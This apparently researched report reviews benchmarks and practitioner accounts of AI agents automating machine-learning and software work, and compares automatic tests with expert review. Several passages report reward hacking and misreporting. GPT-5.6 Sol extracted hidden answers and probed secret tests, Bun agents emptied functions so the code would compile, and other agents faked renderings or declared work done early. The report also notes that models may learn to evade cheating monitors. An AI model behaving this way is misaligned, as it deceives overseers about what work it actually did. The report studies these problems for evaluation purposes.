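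Chan and colleagues also gave o1-preview eight attempts at each competition, and it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. If it had the same 16.9% chance on every competition and every attempt, that figure would have been about 77% (1 − 0.831⁸). Many competitions were beyond the model, as Greenblatt's account of 50% success rates would suggest. Extra time helped less than extra attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions after 24 hours and 11.8% after 100 hours, and it sometimes lost a medal it had already earned because AIDE picked the wrong solution as its best.

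Scores have since risen a long way. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 competitions, or 76.0%, with 48 hours and one GPU. In this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro directs Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash, which does the coding and reviewing. The result comes from a single run with twice the time and a stronger GPU than in 2024, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores. Other systems from 2026 have reported between 50.7% and 70.7%. On the 22 easiest competitions, *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) lists a top score of 80.3% on the public leaderboard. The paper's own system won medals in 40.9% of them in a single pass from a cold start, and in 77.3% after building up a store of reusable skills over several phases.

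Many of the medals come early. *ScienceFlow* (2026) had a medal-winning solution in 35 competitions within four hours and in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs.

Medals are a crude measure, however. In one competition, 150 teams share a perfect score, so only a perfect score wins gold. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a submission scoring 0.99996 there wins no medal, although it beats about 88% of the field. In the same paper, one agent won gold twice as often as another but had a lower average leaderboard position, partly because it produced fewer valid submissions.

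Models may also have been trained on the competitions and their winning solutions. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make them harder for a model to recognise, and GPT-4o's result barely changed (8.4% against 8.5%). They do not claim that the same holds for later models.

MLE-bench tests whether agents can raise their scores in Kaggle competitions, where the organisers had already stated the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the metric. Chan and colleagues note that real AI research often starts without a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the work. Even a perfect medal count would not show whether agents could choose a worthwhile metric themselves.

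### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as in the NanoGPT speedrun. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

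Speed-ups multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings. Opus 4 achieved about one and a half doublings, the human two, and Mythos Preview nearly six. Anthropic advises against reading much into Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a speed-up of real-world training. The comparison between models is more informative, since the code and the checks stayed the same. The comparison with people is weaker because it measures how long a person needs to reach a certain speed-up, not how far a person would get in a week.

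Still, this task fits the theory best, because the check is quick and exact, takes little compute, and can be run as often as needed. Within a year, Anthropic's models went from slightly below the human score to far above it.

### Cheaper checks and more open-ended tasks

Karpathy made the checks even faster with autoresearch, a system he described in early 2026. According to the technology blog techntrek (2026), the agent may edit only one file, which contains a training program for a small language model. Every training run stops after exactly five minutes, which makes the results easier to compare and allows about 12 experiments an hour. The only score is the trained model's prediction error on held-out text.

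Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, in which it made 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%, close to the 2% in the invented example above. When Karpathy applied the same 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster, so the gains weren't limited to the five-minute test. But a five-minute limit rules out any idea that helps only after an hour of training.

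Agents have been catching up with people on the speedrun. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up, even with hints. The agent Prime Intellect tested in 2026 closed about four-fifths of the gap to the human record, though on a different track of the contest.

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) also scores agents automatically, but its problems call for new methods. It uses seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, on subjects such as predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a model forget part of what it has learned. The agent starts from a working baseline program and can score its changes on practice data as it goes. Its final score comes from a hidden test set, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 100 is the best human entry. The best agent, running a Google model from late 2024,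 averaged 9.3, even though only the best of eight attempts at each task counted. Most of that average came from the rainfall task, where it scored 43.1, and it scored roughly zero on three others.

To test whether the agents lacked ideas, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from published papers and top contestants' reports. Its average was 5.4 without these ideas, 3.5 with them, and 7.1 with ideas from another AI system. Differences this small may well be noise, but good ideas clearly weren't enough for the agents to do well. The agents also had fairly few chances to learn from their mistakes. On most of the tasks, a method could take up to half an hour to run, and at that length a five-hour attempt allows only ten runs.

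These models are old, and matching the best human entry is much harder than winning a bronze medal, which partly explains the gap between the 9.3% on MLRC-Bench and the medal rates on MLE-bench. Even so, most agents in MLRC-Bench barely improved on the baseline, although they could query their score and the agents in MLE-bench could not.

PostTrainBench allows a cleaner comparison, because the agent, the time limit and the software stay the same while the target changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in the original paper, and the table shows its results averaged over the four base models. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base models and the official versions that the agent closed.

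| Test | What marks it | Base models | After Opus 4.6's training | Official versions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions correctly) | Exact answers | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | Exact answers | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | Exact answers | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
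| HealthBench, easy version (medical conversations) | A language model | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Test cases | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Exact answers | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | A language model | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

How a task is scored doesn't predict the agent's gain very well. Competition mathematics has exact answers, yet the agent did almost as badly there as on creative writing, and it did better on medical conversations than on either. Results also varied a lot between runs, by around 18 percentage points on BFCL. But the agent could query every one of these scores to check for improvement, so the large differences between tasks must come mostly from how hard it is to teach a small model each skill in ten hours, which quick scoring doesn't change.

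The GPQA result also shows how a score can rise without much learning. The questions are multiple choice, so guessing would give 25%. The base models scored below that because they often failed to answer in the required format, so the agent could have reached 25.5% by teaching them the format and no science. The same problem affects the overall averages. Without any training, base models scored 7.5% when given only the questions and 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The best agent reached 23.2%, so adding examples to the prompt raised the score by about two-thirds as much as the agent did. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats, and to need more advanced methods after that.

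Agents sometimes beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was optimizing for only one test. Newer models have narrowed the overall gap with the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which started at 4.5% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version scored higher than the official one on function calling (93.5% against 84.0%) but far lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

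### What agents do with longer runs

PostTrainBench also varied the time limit. After one hour, agents averaged 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because agents often stopped before ten hours.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, follows agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, 39 of them in science and machine learning. Agents get two kinds of feedback. They can run their own quick tests as often as they like, and they can submit work to a hidden judge, which is slower but more reliable. ByteDance's researchers averaged the best score so far over all the tasks and fitted it with a curve:

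*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)ᵇ)

Here *S* is the score after *t* hours, *C* is the ceiling it approaches, *h* is the time it takes to get halfway to that ceiling, and *b* sets how steeply the score rises. If *b* is 1 and an agent gets halfway in two hours, it will be two-thirds of the way after four hours and 80% after eight. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point on a 100-point scale.

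The researchers call this a scaling law, but the evidence for that formula is thin. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with a typical error of 0.398 points against 0.390 for theirs. The smoothness also comes from averaging, since progress on single tasks often stalls or jumps suddenly. The more useful finding is that agents did better when they continued from their earlier work than when they started afresh each time. So by 2026 agents were learning something from feedback over a long run, not just making many separate guesses. The researchers estimate that the speed of this learning has doubled about every three months since September 2025.

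EdgeBench's tasks took human experts an average of 57 hours. The benchmark doesn't compare agents with people given the same amount of time, so it can't show whether agents now keep up with people over long periods, which they failed to do on RE-Bench.

### Whether the speed of feedback explains the results

Every benchmark described here needs an automatic score, so none shows how agents do on work without one. When agents do worse on tasks with slow feedback than on tasks with fast feedback, the slow-feedback tasks are usually also longer, less familiar or more open-ended. Testing whether slow feedback holds agents back would require giving the same agent the same task and computing power, and changing only how long the score takes to arrive or what it costs. No machine-learning experiment of this kind has turned up so far, although several come close.

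Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled with messy tasks, including those without a clear feedback loop. They rated their tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. On most of their longer tasks, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after controlling for task length. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Because the rating combines feedback with the other features, it can't isolate the effect of feedback. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks, so the messier ones weren't falling further behind.

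Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, which should affect how quickly an agent can train and test a model. It won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of competitions respectively, differences within the range of chance. They read some of the logs and found no case of the agent trying to use the second GPU, and faster feedback can help only an agent that is able to use it.

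There is better evidence that delay matters during training. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained agents on engineering problems where some solutions take much longer to run than others. Rewards for quick solutions came back sooner, which biased training towards solutions that ran fast but scored worse. They corrected for this by giving more weight to rewards from long runs. They also found the final score too coarse, because a nearly correct program earned no more than one that failed completely, so they had another model add progress messages to the code that allowed them to give partial credit. Wei's criterion that a check should rank solutions therefore mattered in practice.

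This kind of training will probably become more common. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks and train agents on them. If developers train agents mostly on tasks that run quickly, agents will get better at those first, even if slow tasks are no harder.

Outside machine learning, *GCAM-Gym* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment on feedback delay. Agents search for climate policies in a simulator, and one of the three settings delays everything they observe by one step without changing the simulator. One step is a very short delay compared with an experiment that takes days, and it mainly affects agents that choose each action after seeing the last result. A system that fixes its whole plan in advance still sees its complete score at the end. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback,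 and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) also keeps the surrounding software fixed, but it varies the form of the feedback, not its delay.

EdgeBench already has queues and waiting periods for submissions to its judge, so its designers could run a version of the experiment by making the wait longer. They would also have to give the agent extra hours so that it could still make as many checks. The longer wait would then hurt the agent only if it forgot what it had been testing or built more work on a mistake while it waited.

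## Experiments that compare automatic scores with expert judgement

A benchmark score measures how well an agent does on an automatic check, which may cover only part of the job. To find out how much it covers, researchers can grade the same work twice, once with automatic tests and once with people who would have to use it. The model, task and time limit are the same, so any difference comes from the grading. If the tests pass more work than people accept, their quick feedback has overstated how much of the job the agent has automated.

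A test can pass bad work (a false pass) or fail good work (a false failure). The gap between the tests' pass rate and people's acceptance rate equals the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures. If the tests pass 60 out of 100 programs and people accept 50, there may be 10 false passes and no false failures, or 25 false passes and 15 false failures. A test with a small gap can therefore still make many mistakes. This calculation also assumes that people's verdicts are correct, although reviewers of the same work often disagree.

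### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with expert judgement to help explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI in an early 2025 trial. The slowdown was puzzling because many of their tasks took about an hour, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of about 50% on tasks of that length in METR's own suite. METR suspected that automatic scoring made the model look more useful than it was.

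METR took 18 tasks from the trial, 15 from a JavaScript library called stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task and submitted a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. METR then ran tests that the agent had never seen, written by the original developers for their own solutions.

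The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then picked one run per task at random and read 15 of the resulting pull requests closely. None was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests and 11 had failed them, and METR recorded which faults each group had:

| Fault | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
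| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in pull requests that passed as in those that failed. The tests showed whether the code worked, but they showed almost nothing about the rest of the job. (With only four passing pull requests, each one accounts for 25 points in the last column.)

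One of the four added a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The developers' 26 test cases were thorough, and the agent's function did the same thing as theirs. But it was longer, included unnecessary checks, and didn't use a function already in the library. It also had formatting errors and inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

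Repairing the pull requests that passed would take an estimated 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. The agent hadn't automated these tasks, but it may have done much of the work. The estimates are rough because METR's staff made them, not the developers, and they leave out the time a developer would spend finding the faults.

Programs can detect some of the faults, such as formatting errors, in seconds. METR's instructions told the agent to run any such checks that a project had, but three of the four passing pull requests still had formatting or typing errors. So part of the gap came from quick checks that the benchmark didn't count and the agent didn't use properly. Writing a program that judges whether documentation is good is much harder.

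Both projects are also large and have unusually strict standards, so METR expects agents to do better on software where documentation and style matter less.

### What maintainers would merge

The follow-up study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the model a real report of a bug or missing feature, and hidden tests check whether its code change solves the problem. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, from three of the projects, to review 296 AI pull requests as they normally would. The pull requests covered 95 of the problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which ones came from AI. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

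The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This shows how noisy expert judgement can be. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on average on the tests than with maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, sometimes only for style, but in other cases because the change broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug.

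METR's study shows that a pass rate on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure the share of real problems that an agent could solve without help. METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of passing review, because the agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while a human developer usually gets to revise. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

The size of the gap also depends on how often the tests rejected valid work. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected valid work, and correcting for that rate barely changed the result. However, METR hadn't chosen those problems at random, and a later look at the benchmark suggests that such false failures are more common.

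### Faults in the tests themselves

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

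In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed the other two.

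The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

These faults mostly cause false failures, which make agents look worse than they are. They also mean that METR probably counted some good work as bad, and that the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points. But they don't affect METR's finding that maintainers would turn down about half of the changes that passed.

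The tests could also overstate ability, because a model that has seen the answers can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled the setting in its reasoning from the project's later release notes.

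OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 200 tasks, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found faults in 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

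Unlike the earlier audit, this one also counted tests that checked too little to catch incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. AI reviewers may therefore be especially likely to miss false passes. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the latest score must have come from broken ones.

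Building a check can take a lot of work even when running it takes almost none. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three independent reviews of each. OpenAI kept only the 500 problems that looked sound, and still found at least 82 bad ones among them.

### Three time horizons for one model

The tests in these studies were hidden from the agents, which mostly tried to solve the problems. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, it had to decide how to count passes the model got by cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its practice submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected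 more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

The model's 50% time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
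| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it may not have honestly tried, so the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

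METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and from the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

The top figure is probably so high because cheating doesn't get much harder as tasks get longer. An honest agent succeeds less often on a 40-hour task than on a two-hour task, but copying a hidden answer takes about the same effort for both. If a model cheats successfully on enough of the longest tasks, its success rate hardly falls with task length, and its estimated horizon is far longer than any task in the suite.

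### Why a check that is cheap to run is cheap to game

Testing takes little effort partly because nobody has to read the work, but this also means nobody notices when a program passes for the wrong reason. A maintainer who found a copied answer in the code would reject it, but a test suite only compares outputs.

An agent that uses an automatic check repeatedly can also learn from the results what the check may miss, as well as what to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to use its practice submissions to find its mistakes, but it used them to learn about the tests. Finally, automatic checks usually need an answer key or test files, which may be on a computer the agent can reach.

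Training rewards these loopholes too, but some models cheat more often than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, compared with 39% for the next most honest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for xAI's Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates that the security company Gray Swan measured in 25 other scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two figures for Opus 5.5 show that the rates depend heavily on the scenarios, but companies differ widely on both measures, so developers seem to have considerable influence over how often their models cheat.

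Reviewers can also catch some of the cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases. This works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. METR warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may already be teaching models to evade monitors.

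Human judges can be fooled too. Mazeika's team noticed agents using image generators to fake 3D renderings in freelance jobs. But fooling a person is usually harder than fooling a scoring script, and a trick that fools one reviewer may not work on the next.

### Whether the gap is closing

Many of these faults can be fixed. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its time-horizon suite and updated 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. OpenAI says flaws are now easier to find because better models can inspect tests and failed attempts in much more detail. If developers improve their tests faster than agents find new loopholes, automatic scores should move closer to expert judgement.

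Benchmark designers could also give partial credit, but this helped little in METR's study of maintainers. When METR counted a change as passing if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. But the easier standard also raised the pass rate of human-written changes, to about 85%. After adjusting for this, METR found much the same gap as before.

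A third option is to have a language model review the work for documentation, style and other things that tests miss. METR said in 2025 that the gap would look less like a fundamental barrier if such reviews were good enough to train on. It had also seen agents make decent progress on these softer goals, and thought their abilities there might be improving about as fast as their ability to write working code, but from a lower starting point.

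METR's data on five models are the most direct evidence on whether this is happening. The table gives the 50% time horizon of each model on SWE-bench Verified, first by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
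| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers' ratings improved much less steadily than test results, and for Sonnet 4.5 the tests give a time horizon about six times as long as the ratings do. But the horizons are unstable because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length. METR trusts only the finding that the tests give much longer horizons, not the apparent difference in growth.

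The pass rates are slightly better evidence. The adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, so the gap widened. This result only just reaches a weak standard of statistical significance. It shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the noise, without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out. The trend also varied by project. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest but seems to have narrowed on scikit-learn.

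Maintainers accepted nearly the same share of code changes from Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A pass-or-fail verdict from maintainers would not have shown the first of these improvements.

Newer models have made large gains on some work that a test suite can't easily grade. According to IT Brew, the best agents could complete 2.5% of the freelance jobs in the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index in 2025, and about 20% a year later. These results don't show whether the gap between automatic scores and expert judgement has narrowed, because nobody graded the same jobs with tests.

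METR looked at judgement more directly in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

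## Reports from AI companies and researchers who use agents

People who use agents at work also give them tasks with poor checks or none, and several have published accounts of the results. These accounts give a rough idea of whether agents are taking over real work in the predicted order, although most come from people who build agents or already had strong views about them.

### Greenblatt's trials

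In early 2026 Greenblatt wrote a scaffold that coordinates many agents and tried it on his own work. According to Redwood Research's post, this work included two software projects that he thinks would each take people three to 30 years of labour, a hard AI research task, and some small empirical AI safety projects. He hasn't said what the software projects or the research task were.

On the software projects, which were huge but easy to check, the agents did what looked to Greenblatt like three to 12 months of useful human work. One program was close to beating a large commercial rival in some respects, or had already done so, but it fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code was low quality.

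Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and which metrics to use. He also had to step in during the runs, because the agents set poor priorities, forgot to clean up their code and tended to declare the work finished before trying any serious improvements. These problems didn't stop the work, since the agents could keep iterating. He thinks 15 minutes of human tips every day or so would help a lot, though he found agents only moderately good at taking advice.

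On the AI research task, agents had to improve something that people had already optimized well. They made the progress a strong professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they weren't good at finding ideas, choosing which ones to investigate or deciding how much effort each deserved. This task was also easy to check, so poor checks can't explain why agents did months' worth of work on the software and only days' worth here. Greenblatt attributes the difference to the shortage of ideas, though the lack of room for improvement probably mattered as well.

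Greenblatt's safety projects were less well specified. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of the work, which he mostly fixed with better instructions and scaffolding. After that, the biggest obstacle was poor judgement, as agents made bad choices or judged results to be good when they weren't. They could still complete pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often made up for their poor judgement by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. This is reasonable when the extra work takes few resources, but it wouldn't help with experiments that need a large share of a company's computers.

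He suspects that judgement in a field comes either from pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) or from reinforcement learning in that field, and that it doesn't carry over well between fields. If so, fields where work is hard to score have to rely on pretraining, which he guesses is improving two or three times more slowly than AI overall. He also thinks some of what looks like stupidity may be misalignment, in which badly designed training rewards have taught agents to cut corners.

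All of this is one person's assessment of his own trials, and he estimated the human times himself. Nobody else can rerun the undisclosed tasks. But the results surprised him, which makes them somewhat more credible. He now estimates that horizons on easily checked software tasks are 20 times those on METR's suite, up from four times, but this estimate is rough, and he considers a gap of well over 100 times plausible.

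His forecast that 50% horizons would reach years to decades by the end of 2026 is hard to check, even with less than three months left. METR's suite can't test it because Claude Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what the suite can measure. A proper check would need a set of very large software projects with known human completion times, and a count of the failures as well as the successes. So far there are only a few well-documented single projects.

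### The Bun port

The best documented of these is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner has worked at Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025, so he is reporting on his employer's model.

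Sumner wanted faster feedback on memory mistakes in Bun. In Zig, the programmer has to release each piece of memory exactly once, and mistakes had been causing crashes and memory leaks for years. A style guide could have reduced these mistakes, but only if reviewers enforced it. The Rust compiler catches many of them before the code runs.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do. Its test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the new version unchanged. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks.

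Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

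None of this code worked at first, but each stage of checking produced a list of things to fix. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Agents fixed those, then the commands that crashed, and then the failing tests. In the first run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were still failing, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, 11 days after starting, once the whole suite passed on all platforms and he had checked that it wasn't skipping any tests. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

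The agents needed supervision. Early on, some of them ran version-control commands that interfered with the others' work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked them to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing code by hand.

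Sumner also lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. In one case, a single line both updated a list of changed files and checked the result. Rust deletes checks of that kind from the released version of a program, so the update disappeared too. In another, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. But 19 is few for a program of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

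There is some outside confirmation that the result works. Sumner says Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found it in his own copy of Claude Code in July. Bun had by then released the Rust version to the public only through its channel for early testers.

At three engineer-years, the port falls within the range that Greenblatt thought agents could manage half the time in March 2026 (a month to several years), and at the lower end of his forecast for December. The port is what one would expect if he is right, but a single success can't confirm a 50% success rate, and engineers whose agents failed at a similar rewrite had less reason to write about it. Sumner also monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, while Greenblatt's figures are for agents working with little help. A port is also easier than most projects of the same size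 because it divides into files that agents can translate in parallel.

### Records from Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have published figures on how much their own staff rely on agents, and in each case the company did the measuring.

| What the company reports | How it got the figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Share of merged code |
| Anthropic: a typical engineer merges 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Lines of code, second quarter of 2026 |
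| Anthropic: research staff produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI | Median estimate in a poll of 130 employees, March 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude succeeds at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks | A Claude model judged the sessions, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026): agents work 3.1 days for every day of human work | Running time of agents in the research organization, mid-August 2026 |
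| OpenAI: over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention | An AI classifier judged the sessions, over six months |

The figures on code are the most reliable but the least informative. Claude's share of code was in the low single digits of percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025, so the increase is very large by any count. But Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and that the true effect in March was probably somewhat smaller than its staff estimated. An agent's running time likewise measures how much people use agents, not how much useful work they do.

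Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, which seems to directly challenge the prediction that tasks with fast empirical feedback will automate first. Anthropic defines open-ended tasks as problems with no clear specification, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Its example is a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

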